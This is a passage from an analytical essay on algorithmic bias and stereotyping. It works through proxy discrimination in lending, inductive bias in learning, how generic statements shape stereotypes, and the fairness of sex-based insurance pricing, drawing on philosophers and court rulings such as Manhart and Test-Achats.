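The third colleague illustrates what Johnson calls the Proxy Problem. If race helped a program predict and engineers stop it from using race, the program will tend to rely on whatever features correlate with race. Removing those features too may make it less accurate.

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two racial groups, A and B. It earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 3 when one defaults, so lending is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 75%. In group A, 90% of applicants would repay, compared with 70% in group B, because families in group B have fewer savings to fall back on. Four fifths of group A live in the north of the city, and four fifths of group B live in the south. Within each group, people in the north and south are equally likely to repay.

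| What the lender's model uses | Predicted repayment | Group A approved | Group B approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90% for A, 70% for B | 100% | 0% | 600 |
| Postcode | 86% in the north, 74% in the south | 80% | 20% | 440 |
| Neither | 80% for everyone | 100% | 100% | 400 |

Without race, the model learns that people in the north repay more often, which is true only because more of them belong to group A. The average prediction for group A is now about 7 points higher than for group B, instead of 20. But the lender's cutoff falls between the two postcodes, so the gap in approvals is still 60 points. The model also makes a new kind of mistake by rejecting 200 people in group A because of where they live, although about 180 of them would have repaid.

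Removing the postcode closes the gap in approvals and lowers profit by a further 40 units, or about 9%. The second half of Johnson's dilemma applies here, but only mildly. It would be worse if the postcode carried useful information of its own.

Real systems have many more features than this. Suppose several features each match a person's group 80% of the time, as the postcode does, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among three of them would identify the group about 90% of the time, and a vote among five about 94%. An engineer could check each feature separately, judge it too weak to reveal race, and still build a model that depends on race almost as much as before.

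In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender from a word embedding by finding the direction that separates words like "he" and "she" and deleting it from words that should be neutral. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg tested this method on the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards male or female. After the correction, a clustering program could still sort the words into their original two groups with about 93% accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words that had leaned female.

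### Is there an algorithmic solution?

Johnson concludes that the problem has no "purely algorithmic" solution, but changes to data or code can still reduce a bias. Filtering the Twitter posts reduced the hostility in GPT-2's output, and reasoning reduced Claude's stereotyped pairings.

In 2011, Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor described a better way to handle proxies, which uses the label instead of deleting it. The lender first fits a model with both race and postcode, so that the weight on each reflects only what it adds to the prediction. When predicting, the lender then enters the same average value of race for everybody. In the example, the fitted model would attribute the whole difference to race and none to postcode. It would predict 80% for every applicant, so the postcode could stay in the model without doing harm.

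Suppose instead that a large employer in the south has closed, so that 74% of people there would repay, compared with 86% in the north, whatever their race. The lender's records *without* race would look the same as before. With race included, the fitted model would attribute the whole difference to postcode, so the method would leave the predictions at 86% and 74%, and the lender would still approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

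A lender needs to keep the label in its records to find out which of the two situations it is in. Johnson mentions using the label openly as an alternative in a footnote, agrees that it may be needed, and leaves the details for later work. Using the label openly is a stronger reply to her Proxy Problem than its place in a footnote suggests, though the law may restrict a lender's use of race even for this purpose.

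But the second situation also supports a more modest version of her claim. The method has removed the part of the postcode's effect that came from its correlation with race, and a large gap remains. Some people would accept the gap as a fair reflection of risk, while others would object that group B lives in the south because of past housing discrimination, and no calculation on the lender's records can settle that disagreement.

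People also have to decide what an algorithm should be accurate about. Johnson describes a philosophy department that hides applicants' names and relies on their publications. She cites estimates that women write 14 to 16% of papers in philosophy journals but hold about 25% of posts, so this apparently neutral measure would disadvantage them. Ignoring publications might make the department worse at choosing people who will publish, but whether it would also make the department worse at choosing good philosophers depends on why women publish less. If journals or senior colleagues have held them back, a committee that gave publications less weight could choose better philosophers while scoring worse against its own records of success.

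## Is stereotyping a weak form of machine learning?

In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) imagines that Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics and all three reject her. The first evaluator has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking than men. The second sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary somehow seems less suitable. The third programme uses software trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers. Johnson argues that the two people and the software share a bias, because each concludes that Mary is unsuitable from the fact that she is a woman.

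Calling stereotyping a weak form of machine learning combines three claims. The first is that both are induction, or inference from past cases to new ones. The second is that stereotyping does this crudely, while machines do it well. The third is that machine learning applied to people is itself stereotyping. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the other two.

### Why learning needs a bias

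Johnson's slogan is that "bias exists anywhere induction does". A bias in this sense is an assumption that goes beyond the evidence and steers a learner towards some conclusions rather than others. Eyesight depends on such assumptions. A shaded circle on a page could be a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below, or flat ink. People see a bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above, as it usually does on land. A deep-sea creature used to light from cracks in the seabed would do better to assume that light comes from below.

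The computer scientist Tom Mitchell also argued, in 1980, that a learning program needs assumptions beyond its examples to classify new cases. Suppose a program has to learn a yes-or-no rule about people from whether they are over 40, whether they have a degree and whether they live in the north. There are eight possible kinds of person and 256 possible rules. After the program has seen the correct answers for six of the eight kinds, four rules still fit. For each of the two unseen kinds, two of those rules give "yes" and two give "no", so the examples provide no reason to prefer either answer, however accurate they are. One assumption that would help the program choose is that similar people get similar answers, which is the basis of nearest-neighbour classification.

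In a 2022 book, the philosopher Thomas Kelly instead defines a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as the norm of believing what the evidence supports. On this definition, calling something biased is always a criticism. Both definitions have awkward cases. The assumption about light seems to be a bias but is usually helpful, while someone who always mispronounces "Gödel" departs from a norm without being biased. The choice of definition matters less than it may seem, because Johnson also needs norms to separate harmful biases from useful ones.

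Stereotyping and machine learning both rely on assumptions to generalize, but so do eyesight and every other way of learning from experience. The argument also doesn't justify any particular assumption. A learner needs some assumption to generalize from six kinds of person to eight, but it doesn't have to be an assumption about women.

### When experience should make stereotypes accurate

If stereotypes come from induction, good evidence should produce good stereotypes. Villiger (2023), in *Stereotypes and self-fulfilling prophecies in the Bayesian brain*, bases a version of this argument on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and, when its predictions are wrong, revises its model of the world roughly according to Bayes's theorem. For example, a Chinese woman in the Netherlands notices that the people she meets are tall and comes to expect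 Dutch people to be tall. Meeting a few short ones will not change her mind, because she has already met many tall ones.

According to this theory, stereotypes exist to make other people less surprising, and they would fail at this if they were mostly wrong. Villiger concludes that stereotypes should be largely rational, and that they should also be largely accurate if the people someone has met roughly represent the group.

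Films can violate this condition. Villiger suggests that decades of Hollywood films with naive blonde characters helped spread the unsupported belief that blonde women are unintelligent. A viewer could learn accurately from those films and still end up with a false belief. The psychologist Perry Hinton calls such associations "culture in mind" and attributes them to what people encounter around them rather than to a fault in how they learn.

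Villiger does not estimate how often the condition holds, and it probably varies greatly between beliefs. It is most plausible for visible traits in groups that people meet every day without choosing to, such as the heights of men and women, and much less plausible for groups that people rarely meet. In a 2013 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute, three quarters of white Americans named only white people when asked whom they discussed important matters with. People in that position rely heavily on news, fiction and hearsay for their beliefs about other groups. Choosing whom to deal with skews the sample further, as it did in the Toma City experiments.

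Even a random sample may be too small. If 10% of a group have some trait, a person who meets five random members has a 59% chance of meeting nobody with the trait and a 33% chance of meeting exactly one. So about 92% of the time, the share this person sees will be either 0% or 20%, which is double the true figure.

A large, random sample would not guarantee accuracy either if people more easily remember the members who set a group apart. Villiger acknowledges that several known biases seem to distort stereotypes, but replies that they are unlikely to make all stereotypes inaccurate. This is much weaker than claiming that most stereotypes are accurate. The theory is also unsettled. McGovern and Otten (2024), in *Priors and prejudice*, use it to explain how prejudice affects perception, but acknowledge that a review found mixed support for its main principles.

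In predictive processing, people can also make a prediction accurate by changing the world to fit it. Someone who expects a tidy room and finds a mess can tidy up. A teacher who expects little of a pupil may discourage the pupil and so turn out to be right. Villiger cites a 2018 experiment in which one person's expectation shifted another's behaviour by about 0.65 standard deviations, and two people with similar expectations together shifted it by 1.69. If results like these hold outside the laboratory, some stereotypes are accurate partly because people act on them, and their accuracy is weak evidence that anyone learned them well.

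### Beliefs that people are told

People learn many beliefs about groups from what others say rather than from observing members. They usually hear these beliefs as generic sentences, such as "boys play with trucks", which describe a category without specifying "all", "most" or "some". As *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) points out, one boy who never plays with trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not the generic version.

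The frequency of a trait does not reliably predict whether people will accept a generic sentence about it. In an experiment described in *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (2019), people accepted sentences like "tigers have stripes" 96% of the time. They accepted ones like "ducks lay eggs" 85% of the time, though only adult females lay eggs, and ones like "sharks attack people" 77% of the time, though hardly any sharks do. Yet Rothermund and Deutsch (2025) note in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* that "Germans are right-handed" seems false to people, although most Germans are.

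Danger may explain the shark example. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that people generalise readily about harmful traits because failing to avoid a dangerous animal does more harm than avoiding a harmless one. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, confirmed that danger makes people more willing to accept a generic, but found that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

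Generics can also exaggerate how common a trait is as they pass from one person to another. In 2010 Andrei Cimpian and colleagues found that people accepted a generic about an unfamiliar animal on fairly weak evidence, but that people who heard one assumed nearly all the animals had the trait. Because a generic gives no number, this can happen without anyone miscounting. A speaker who has found three out of ten members of a group to be dangerous may say "they are dangerous", and a listener may conclude that almost all of them are.

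These beliefs seem to affect how people judge individuals. In 2017 Matthew Hammond and Cimpian measured how strongly people agreed with generics about a group and how many of its members they thought had the trait. Agreement with the generics better predicted what people expected of an unfamiliar member. This supports Bian and Cimpian's objection to measuring stereotypes by asking for percentages.

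People do use frequencies when they form generic beliefs. In the first of three experiments by Rothermund and Deutsch, 219 people learned about eight members of each of two invented kinds of sea creature. Some traits belonged to only one kind and others were equally common in both. Participants were more willing to accept generics about distinctive traits than about shared ones, but only for the kind they had learned about second, apparently because they could compare it with the first. A regression fitted to the same 16 creatures would give the same result regardless of the order in which they were presented. Rothermund and Deutsch add that people typically learn about minorities second, which could make minorities' distinctive traits especially prominent.

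Language models also learn from what people say, so learning this way does not distinguish stereotypes from all machine learning. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Microsoft shut Tay down 16 hours later, after the chatbot had endorsed Nazi ideology. Johnson uses this example to illustrate how a program can absorb the views of the people around it. Ordinary text is misleading in less obvious ways, because people write about what is worth mentioning. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme reported in 2013 that, in a large collection of text, mentions that people "murdered" were several times as common as mentions that they "blinked".

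Models that learn from labelled examples may also depend on other people's opinions. Osborne, Omrani and Dehghani (2023) point out in *The Sins of the Parents Are to Be Laid Upon the Children* that paid annotators often supply the labels, including for subjective questions such as whether a message expresses a moral view. The contrast with human hearsay is therefore clearest for models trained on recorded outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans.

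A language model may also interpret a generic differently from the person who wrote it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models differed in how they interpreted scientific conclusions written as generics.

### Essences and causes

People often think that members of a group share a hidden, unchanging nature that causes their visible traits, a belief psychologists call essentialism. Westra argues in *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy* that stereotypes are mainly essentialist beliefs about character traits. People use these traits to guess what someone wants or intends. In a 1980 study by Andrew Sagar and Janet Schofield, for example, children looked at pictures of ambiguous acts, such as bumping into someone in a corridor, and judged them meaner and more threatening when the child doing them was black.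 Using a prior to interpret an ambiguous act is consistent with Bayes's theorem, as long as the observer does not then count the interpretation as new evidence about the group.

Johnson observes that the same stereotype can rest on a belief in an essence or on a learned probability. Someone might think that men are dangerous by nature, or might just associate men with danger after seeing many violent men on television. Johnson suggests that arguments would work better against the first belief and counterexamples against the second, so an attempt to correct one could leave the other unchanged.

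The difference also matters when circumstances change. Villiger imagines a country where asylum seekers cannot legally work while they wait months or years for a decision. It would not be surprising if more of them broke the law by working, and statistics showing this could be accurate. If the government then lets them work, someone who believes that asylum seekers are lawbreakers by nature will expect no change. A model trained on the old records will also predict no change until engineers retrain it. But someone who has asked why the correlation exists can predict that it will weaken as soon as the law changes.

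Even young children look for reasons why a group has the traits it does. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, used generic sentences to describe an invented social group to 240 American children aged 4 to 9. The children always inferred that the group's traits were no accident, but the 4- and 5-year-olds attributed them to upbringing. Older children attributed cultural traits to upbringing and biological traits to an essence. Generic language therefore does not force people to believe in essences. However, the children had no history with the invented group, and they might be less flexible about a group they had already learned to fear.

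Language models, like people, can now suggest possible causes of a correlation, drawing on what people have written about it, while a simple program that ranks job applicants cannot. This ability helps people and language models only if they use it when they make the prediction.

### Motives and objectives

Motivational explanations of stereotypes suggest a more basic objection to the comparison with machine learning. If people hold a stereotype because it serves their status or loyalties, its errors are not a sign of weak learning, and more data would not necessarily correct them.

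Trained systems can also serve goals other than accuracy. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of YouTube, whose engineers designed its recommendation system to maximise viewing time and clicks. This served the company, which sells advertising, better than it served viewers who wanted reliable information. The company's interests affected the system's output much as a person's interests can affect a belief, although the system had no loyalty or status of its own to protect. But engineers can look up what a system maximises and change it, while people may not know why they hold a belief.

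### Do machines do it better?

The table compares someone who relies on a stereotype with a trained model.

| | Person using a stereotype | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Often a few acquaintances, plus hearsay | Thousands of records or more, up to trillions of words |
| How cases are selected | By where the person lives, whom they choose to deal with and what others tell them | By what institutions recorded or people wrote, though engineers can collect more |
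| Number of features | A few obvious labels, plus whatever the person notices | From a handful to many thousands |
| What is being optimised | Accuracy, in competition with effort, status and loyalty | A stated measure, such as average error, which may be the wrong one |
| Testing on unseen cases | Rare, and many guesses never get feedback | Routine, but usually on cases from the same source |
| Sensitivity to individual evidence | Close to Bayes's theorem in some tasks, too weak in others | Depends on the model, and limited to what the input contains |
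| Explaining or withholding a judgment | Can ask why, or wait for more evidence, but often does neither | Can abstain below a set level of confidence; a language model can give reasons, which may not be the real ones |

Statistical prediction has a good record in some fields. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgments about health and behaviour with predictions from formulas or other fixed procedures. The fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Many were simple, so sophisticated learning cannot explain the whole advantage. They probably did better partly because they treat every case consistently, which experts don't do.

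Having more features may not improve predictions much. In a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades, using thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with four features. The teams used methods from 2017, but even better methods cannot recover information that is missing from the records.

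The language models that researchers tested exaggerated political differences more than people did, and they segregated equally able groups more in the hiring game. The claim that stereotyping is a crude version of what machines do well is therefore most convincing for models trained on recorded outcomes and tested on people like those they will be used on. Some of these models' advantages come from good engineering practice rather than the algorithm, so a manager who wrote down a prediction about every new employee and checked it a year later would have some of the same advantages.

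### Stereotypes and other biases in machines

A model that lowers its prediction for Mary because she is a woman, or because of a proxy for her sex, does what a stereotype does, whether or not it has anything like a belief. Calling every prediction from a class of past cases stereotyping, as some people do, makes the word too broad to be useful, because it then also covers a doctor who interprets a blood test by looking at earlier patients with similar results. It is more useful to ask how much a prediction depends on a social group and how far evidence about the individual can change it.

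When the pandemic led the British authorities to cancel exams in 2020, they used a formula to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. Stinson explains that if a school had never had a pupil with an A*, the top grade, the formula could not predict one, however good a pupil's own record was. The formula was a statistical procedure and not a modern learning system, but it used a pupil's school much as a stereotype uses a person's group.

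Other systems disadvantage a group without using any prediction or belief about it, accurate or not. In Stinson's example, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, waited an extra two weeks.

Such cases count against the view that bias always comes from the data. In 2020, after a program for sharpening photographs turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Stinson replies that the choice of algorithm can also create bias, and complains that Johnson's 2020 article on algorithmic bias considered only biased datasets. Johnson's wider thesis is compatible with Stinson's point, since the assumptions Mitchell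 described are part of the learning method. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that values also enter into the design of algorithms.

One of Stinson's examples is k-means clustering, which is designed to minimise the total squared distance from people to their nearest cluster centre. Suppose that in a large group, 50 people score 0 on some measure and another 50 score 10, while all five people in a small group score 18. With two clusters, the program puts one centre at 0 and the other at about 10.7. Everyone in the large group is then within a point of a centre, but the small group is more than seven points from the nearest one, even though the data are complete and correct.

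In 2021 Mehrdad Ghadiri and colleagues proposed a fairer version that minimises the average squared distance for whichever group is worse off. In this example, it would move the second centre to about 14.7. The small group would be 3.3 points from it instead of 7.3, but the 50 people who scored 10 would be 4.7 points away instead of 0.7. More data of the same kind would not show which arrangement is better.

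## When an accurate generalisation is still unfair

Better data and better methods would correct many of the errors in people's stereotypes and in trained models. But a careful young man would still have reason to ask why he should pay more for car insurance because other young men crash.

In an invented example, an insurer covers equal numbers of young men and young women. Each year 6% of the men and 3% of the women make a claim, and the average claim for both costs €5,000. Leaving out overheads, the insurer must charge each man €300 and each woman €150 to cover the claims, or everyone €225 if it charges both sexes the same. The higher price for men is accurate on average, and nobody at the company needs to dislike men to charge it. Yet 94% of the men will pay €150 more than the women without making a claim that year.

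Cao and Banaji describe this kind of conflict as one between the base rate principle, which favours whatever is statistically more likely, and the fairness principle, which treats individuals from different groups as equally likely to have a trait. Charging men more is discrimination in the broad sense of unequal treatment, but it may or may not be wrong, and accuracy alone cannot settle the question. In an example from Sangiuliano's encyclopedia entry *Discrimination*, a restaurant owner correctly predicts that racist customers will stay away if he hires waiters of a certain race, but few people would accept this as a reason not to hire them.

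### Treating people as individuals

In 1965, Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, stopped serving customers who looked gay or did not dress as men or women were expected to, because the management thought young gay people caused trouble. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, handed out leaflets saying that each individual's behaviour was what mattered. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, points out that this complaint would hold even if young gay customers really had been rowdier than others.

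A ban on judging people by their group, though, forbids too much if taken literally. In one of Beeghly's examples, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket sees someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. She is judging a stranger by group membership but does nothing wrong.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 2003 that relying on a sound generalisation is not wrong in itself, because nobody can make decisions without generalising. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, defend the ideal of treating people as individuals but explain that this also requires generalising. A clean driving record, like the employer's test score, is informative only because of how other people with the same result turned out.

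Schauer's argument shows that generalising is not always wrong, but not that every generalisation is acceptable. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. An insurer that sets premiums by sex without asking about driving records fails this test, while one that uses both passes. An insurer that ignores sex also fails, because sex is relevant and easy to find out. On this definition, a law requiring equal premiums for men and women would stop insurers from treating customers as individuals, so if such a law is fair, it must be fair for some other reason.

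Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the idea on respect for autonomy. As Beeghly explains, Eidelson sets two conditions. A person judging someone must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how they have chosen to live, and must not belittle their capacity to choose. Ten years of careful driving is such evidence. An insurer that takes a driver's record into account may still charge by sex, and a new driver, who has no record, could not complain that the insurer had ignored it. The second condition rules out thinking that men by nature cannot help being reckless, but not observing that they crash more often.

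Both definitions depend on what information is reasonably available, which Beeghly thinks makes them too forgiving. An employee at Dewey's could have learned more about a teenager by chatting to him, but the employee might have lost his job for it. That gives the employee an excuse, but the teenager still has the same complaint. What information is reasonably available also changes with technology. As devices that record speed and braking become cheaper, an insurer has less excuse for relying on a driver's sex, though some drivers would rather pay more than have their insurer monitor their driving.

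### Whether a belief can wrong someone

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, hosted a dinner at a private club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the black men in the building worked there, her guess that he did too followed an accurate base rate.

The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief about someone based on accurate group statistics can wrong that person even if the believer never acts on it. In one example, a waiter relies on accurate figures to predict that a black diner will tip less than average. Basu holds that this belief needs more evidence than a harmless one because it can wrong the diner. Sarah Moss argued in 2018 that people who judge someone by race often have a moral duty to keep in mind that this individual may be an exception. Group statistics cannot rule that out, so in Moss's view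 they do not give knowledge about the individual. Both views are forms of moral encroachment, the idea that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge.

Georgi Gardiner replied in 2018 that most of these beliefs already fail ordinary standards of evidence. Franklin told the woman that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one, so by Bayes's theorem he had no chance of being an attendant, whatever the base rate. James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson raised a different problem in 2021, arguing that the main reasons for applying moral encroachment to beliefs apply equally to degrees of confidence. Someone whose evidence supports a probability of 6% might then be morally required to hold a different one, which is much harder to accept than a duty to be slow to judge.

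The insurer does not believe that any particular young man will crash. It gives him a 94% chance of making no claim, so it already accepts that he is probably not one of the men who raise the average. Moral encroachment therefore better explains what was wrong at the club than what might be wrong with an actuary's table.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Tamar Gendler used Franklin's story in 2011 to argue that to be fair, people in a racially unequal society must either be less than fully rational, by ignoring relevant statistics, or keep the statistics in mind and work to resist the associations that come with them.

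Gendler drew on experiments that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, in which participants set fire insurance premiums. Participants generally accepted higher premiums for neighbourhoods with more fires, but many politically liberal participants refused to use the same figures when they read that those neighbourhoods were mostly black. People in the doctor studies similarly condemned a judgment that followed from the base rates.

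Alex Madva argued in 2016 that people can know a statistic without having it come to mind whenever they meet a member of the group. A sociologist needs figures on race and employment for research, but not when looking for a cloakroom attendant. Katherine Puddifoot argued in 2017 that even accurate stereotypes make people misremember individuals and misread ambiguous behaviour, so suppressing them can make judgements more accurate.

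These are good replies about people, but they do not help the insurer, which has to set a price and whose formula is not subject to memory errors. If it ignores sex, every premium is €75 away from the best estimate. Ignoring sex still loses little information. In the example, sex accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in who makes a claim, because most people of either sex make none.

Competition raises the cost for an insurer that stops pricing by sex on its own. If it charges everyone €225 while its rivals charge women €150, the women will leave, and it will lose €75 on each man who stays. An insurer that thinks pricing by sex is unfair may therefore be unable to give it up unless the law requires its rivals to do the same.

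### Building on an earlier injustice

A generalisation about a group can be accurate because the group was treated badly. In the 1990s, some American insurers refused to cover women whose partners had beaten them, since these women were more likely to be injured again. Deborah Hellman argues that such a refusal is wrong because it compounds an injustice, meaning that it uses the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to disadvantage the victims further. The insurer did not commit the abuse, and its prediction may have been right, but it denied the women cover because they had been abused.

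Hellman's argument also applies to life insurance priced by race. In 1881 Prudential, an American insurer, began paying black policyholders a third less than white ones for the same premiums, because black people died younger on average. To the extent that poverty and discrimination shortened their lives, the lower payouts added to the harm.

But this argument gives young male drivers little reason to object to higher premiums, because their accidents do not result from an injustice against men. It does not easily explain why women, who live longer, should not pay more for a pension. It also distinguishes between people in similar situations. A woman injured in an assault and a woman with the same injuries from a fall may cost the same to insure, but only the first can object to a higher premium on these grounds. Hellman treats compounding as one reason against a decision, which other reasons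 can outweigh, so the second woman may still have a different complaint.

### No single wrong

In *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, Beeghly (2025) concludes that stereotyping is not always wrong and that no single feature explains every case in which it is. The wrong may involve a failure to treat people as individuals, prejudice, disrespect, harm, or a loss of equality or freedom. These tend to occur together because they have common causes, but any of them may be absent. Nearly all were present at Dewey's. Men who pay more for car insurance suffer a modest financial harm, and insurers may partly neglect their individual records, but the men do not face the same contempt or exclusion from public life.

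This comparison fits most people's sense that Dewey's behaved much worse than the insurer, but it does not show whether the insurer did anything wrong. Harm alone cannot settle that, since equal premiums would cost women €75 more each. Puddifoot (2026), in a review of Beeghly's book, objects that her account gives no way to settle such disputes. Beeghly gives special weight to the experience of people who have been stereotyped, but her definition of stereotyping is so broad that this includes everybody. Puddifoot adds that giving priority to the groups who have suffered the worst stereotyping already assumes an answer to what makes stereotyping bad.

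### Errors that people experience as harmful

Using a base rate, even an accurate one, affects who suffers from a system's mistakes. A translation system that writes "he" for every doctor, because most doctors are men, makes all its pronoun mistakes about women. Each of these mistakes adds as much to the error rate as any other, but the people affected may not consider them equivalent.

In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied reactions to software that finds objects in photographs. They first asked 80 people whether Americans associate certain objects with men or women. More than half said yes for 13 of the 80 objects, linking handbags to women and trucks to men, for example. Nobody said yes for 18 objects, including keyboards, which earlier research on biased image recognition had treated as stereotypically male.

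The researchers then showed 600 people a page of search results from an imaginary photo album. In one version, the software had wrongly found objects such as ovens in pictures of women, which fits a stereotype. In others, it had wrongly found ovens in pictures of men, or neutral objects such as bowls in pictures of women. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs, their attitudes or how they labelled new pictures.

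Another 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype about 1.1 points higher than neutral ones and 0.7 points higher than errors that went against a stereotype. Men's ratings did not differ significantly.

In a further experiment with 300 people and more objects, women again minded errors that fitted a stereotype more than errors that went against one, by 0.25 points. Men instead minded errors that went against a stereotype more, by 0.34 points. The men's difference came from errors about things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. For other objects, they rated the two kinds of error about the same.

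Wang and colleagues suggest that these men may have felt their masculinity threatened or been hostile to transgender people, and that, if so, designers should give their distress less weight. This is plausible, but the experiment tested neither explanation. Discounting their distress also raises Puddifoot's difficulty, because deciding whose distress counts requires a prior view of what is wrong.

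Participants' beliefs did not change, but this is weak evidence that stereotyped errors are harmless, since participants saw only one page of results. Wang and colleagues note that any effects on beliefs may build up over years. The ratings are better evidence of how people react when they learn of an error than of how it affects them later. The ratings are still a reason for developers to count stereotyped errors separately, because two systems with the same error rate can make very different numbers of stereotyped errors.

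### Pensions in Los Angeles

Courts have decided cases in which nobody disputed the statistics. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power calculated that its 2,000 female employees would live a few years longer on average than its 10,000 male employees, and so would cost more in pensions. It therefore made women contribute 14.84% more than comparable men.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the city's Department of Water and Power, which had required female employees to contribute more to its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex, and the Court held that "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify disadvantaging an individual whom it does not fit. Many of the women would die sooner than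 the average man, and they would have taken home less pay throughout their careers with no extra pension benefits in return.

The Department argued that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that insurance always involves subsidies, as when healthy people help pay for the sick. It also said that life expectancy differs by race, but nobody could lawfully set contributions by race. It added that part of the difference in life expectancy between the sexes might be due to men smoking more.

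Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in dissent that an employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but nobody can find out in advance when she will die. He saw no reason to reject reliable statistics when individual evidence is unavailable. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition would support him, at least if the Department had also used whatever else it could reasonably learn about each employee's health. The majority's position makes more sense as a decision that sex is the wrong basis for a charge than as a demand for better predictions, because requiring equal contributions does not help anyone predict how long an employee will live.

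The ruling left a large gap because an employer could still give each retiree an equal sum to spend on a pension from a private insurer, which could offer women less per month. In 1983 the Court closed part of this gap by forbidding employers to offer plans that paid women less. Title VII does not apply to insurance that people buy for themselves.

### Insurance premiums in Europe

A 2004 European directive required equal insurance premiums and benefits for men and women, but it let governments allow differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of this exemption for life insurance. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2011, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats*, that the exemption would be invalid from 21 December 2012.

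The Court reasoned that the directive already treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption without a time limit worked against the directive's aim. It did not hold that prices based on accurate statistics are always unfair.

Kokott (2010), the Advocate General who advised the Court on the case, had gone further by comparing sex to race, because people cannot choose either and neither changes naturally with time. She accepted that insurers have to group people, but wrote that it would plainly be wrong to charge people more for medical insurance because their skin colour raised their risk of skin cancer. She also objected that insurers were using sex as a substitute for things that are harder to record, such as work, diet and smoking, and said that convenience did not justify this.

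Lack of choice cannot be the whole explanation. The European Commission (2011) said in its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* that insurers could still use family medical history, which nobody chooses either. Kokott's comparison with race depends on something more, such as the long history of unequal treatment by sex. That history mostly disadvantaged women, whereas equal car insurance premiums benefit men.

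European insurers protested that their prices were based on solid evidence, according to *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (JURIST, 2011). In a briefing, the law firm CMS expected women to pay more for car insurance and men to receive smaller annuities, which are regular payments for life bought with a lump sum.

The Commission also allowed insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, provided they are "true risk factors in their own right", but that condition is hard to enforce. In a 2015 study of British car insurance, the economist Stephen McDonald found signs that insurers had begun to charge young drivers more if they worked in jobs done mostly by men. Some of those jobs may involve riskier driving, but others may just be proxies for sex, the same problem that arose when the hypothetical lender deleted race.

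The American ruling in *Manhart* applies to employers' pensions but not to private insurance. The European Commission considered that the *Test-Achats* ruling applied to private insurance but not to occupational pensions, where a separate directive allowed different benefits for men and women if actuarial data justified them.

### Why age limits often survive

Legal systems accept many generalisations about age that they would reject about sex. The Commission's guidelines left insurers free to use age and disability, subject to national law. Minimum ages for driving and voting exclude some people who would drive or vote well.

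In 1976, the US Supreme Court upheld a rule based on age and struck down one based on sex. Massachusetts made its state police officers retire at 50, and the Court upheld the rule when Robert Murgia, an officer in excellent health, challenged it. Later that year, the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had shown that police arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The Court thought this elevenfold difference was far too little to justify restricting all young men.

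Age limits are not always lawful. American law now protects most workers over 40 from age discrimination, and in 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer defending an age limit on safety grounds must show that nearly everyone above the limit is unfit or that testing individuals is impractical. This is close to Burger's argument about pensions. In 2010, the European Court of Justice allowed a German fire service to recruit only people aged 30 or under. A year later, it rejected a rule that made Lufthansa's pilots stop flying at 60, because national and international rules let pilots continue until 65.

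One reason to treat age differently is that, as Kokott noted, it changes. A driver who pays more at 20 because of his age will pay less at 40, so nearly everyone who drives from youth pays the higher price at some point. When men are charged more for being men, women never pay that higher price. This argument works better for premiums than for jobs, since a healthy officer who has to retire at 50 cannot regain the lost years of work.

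## What fairness can require when groups differ

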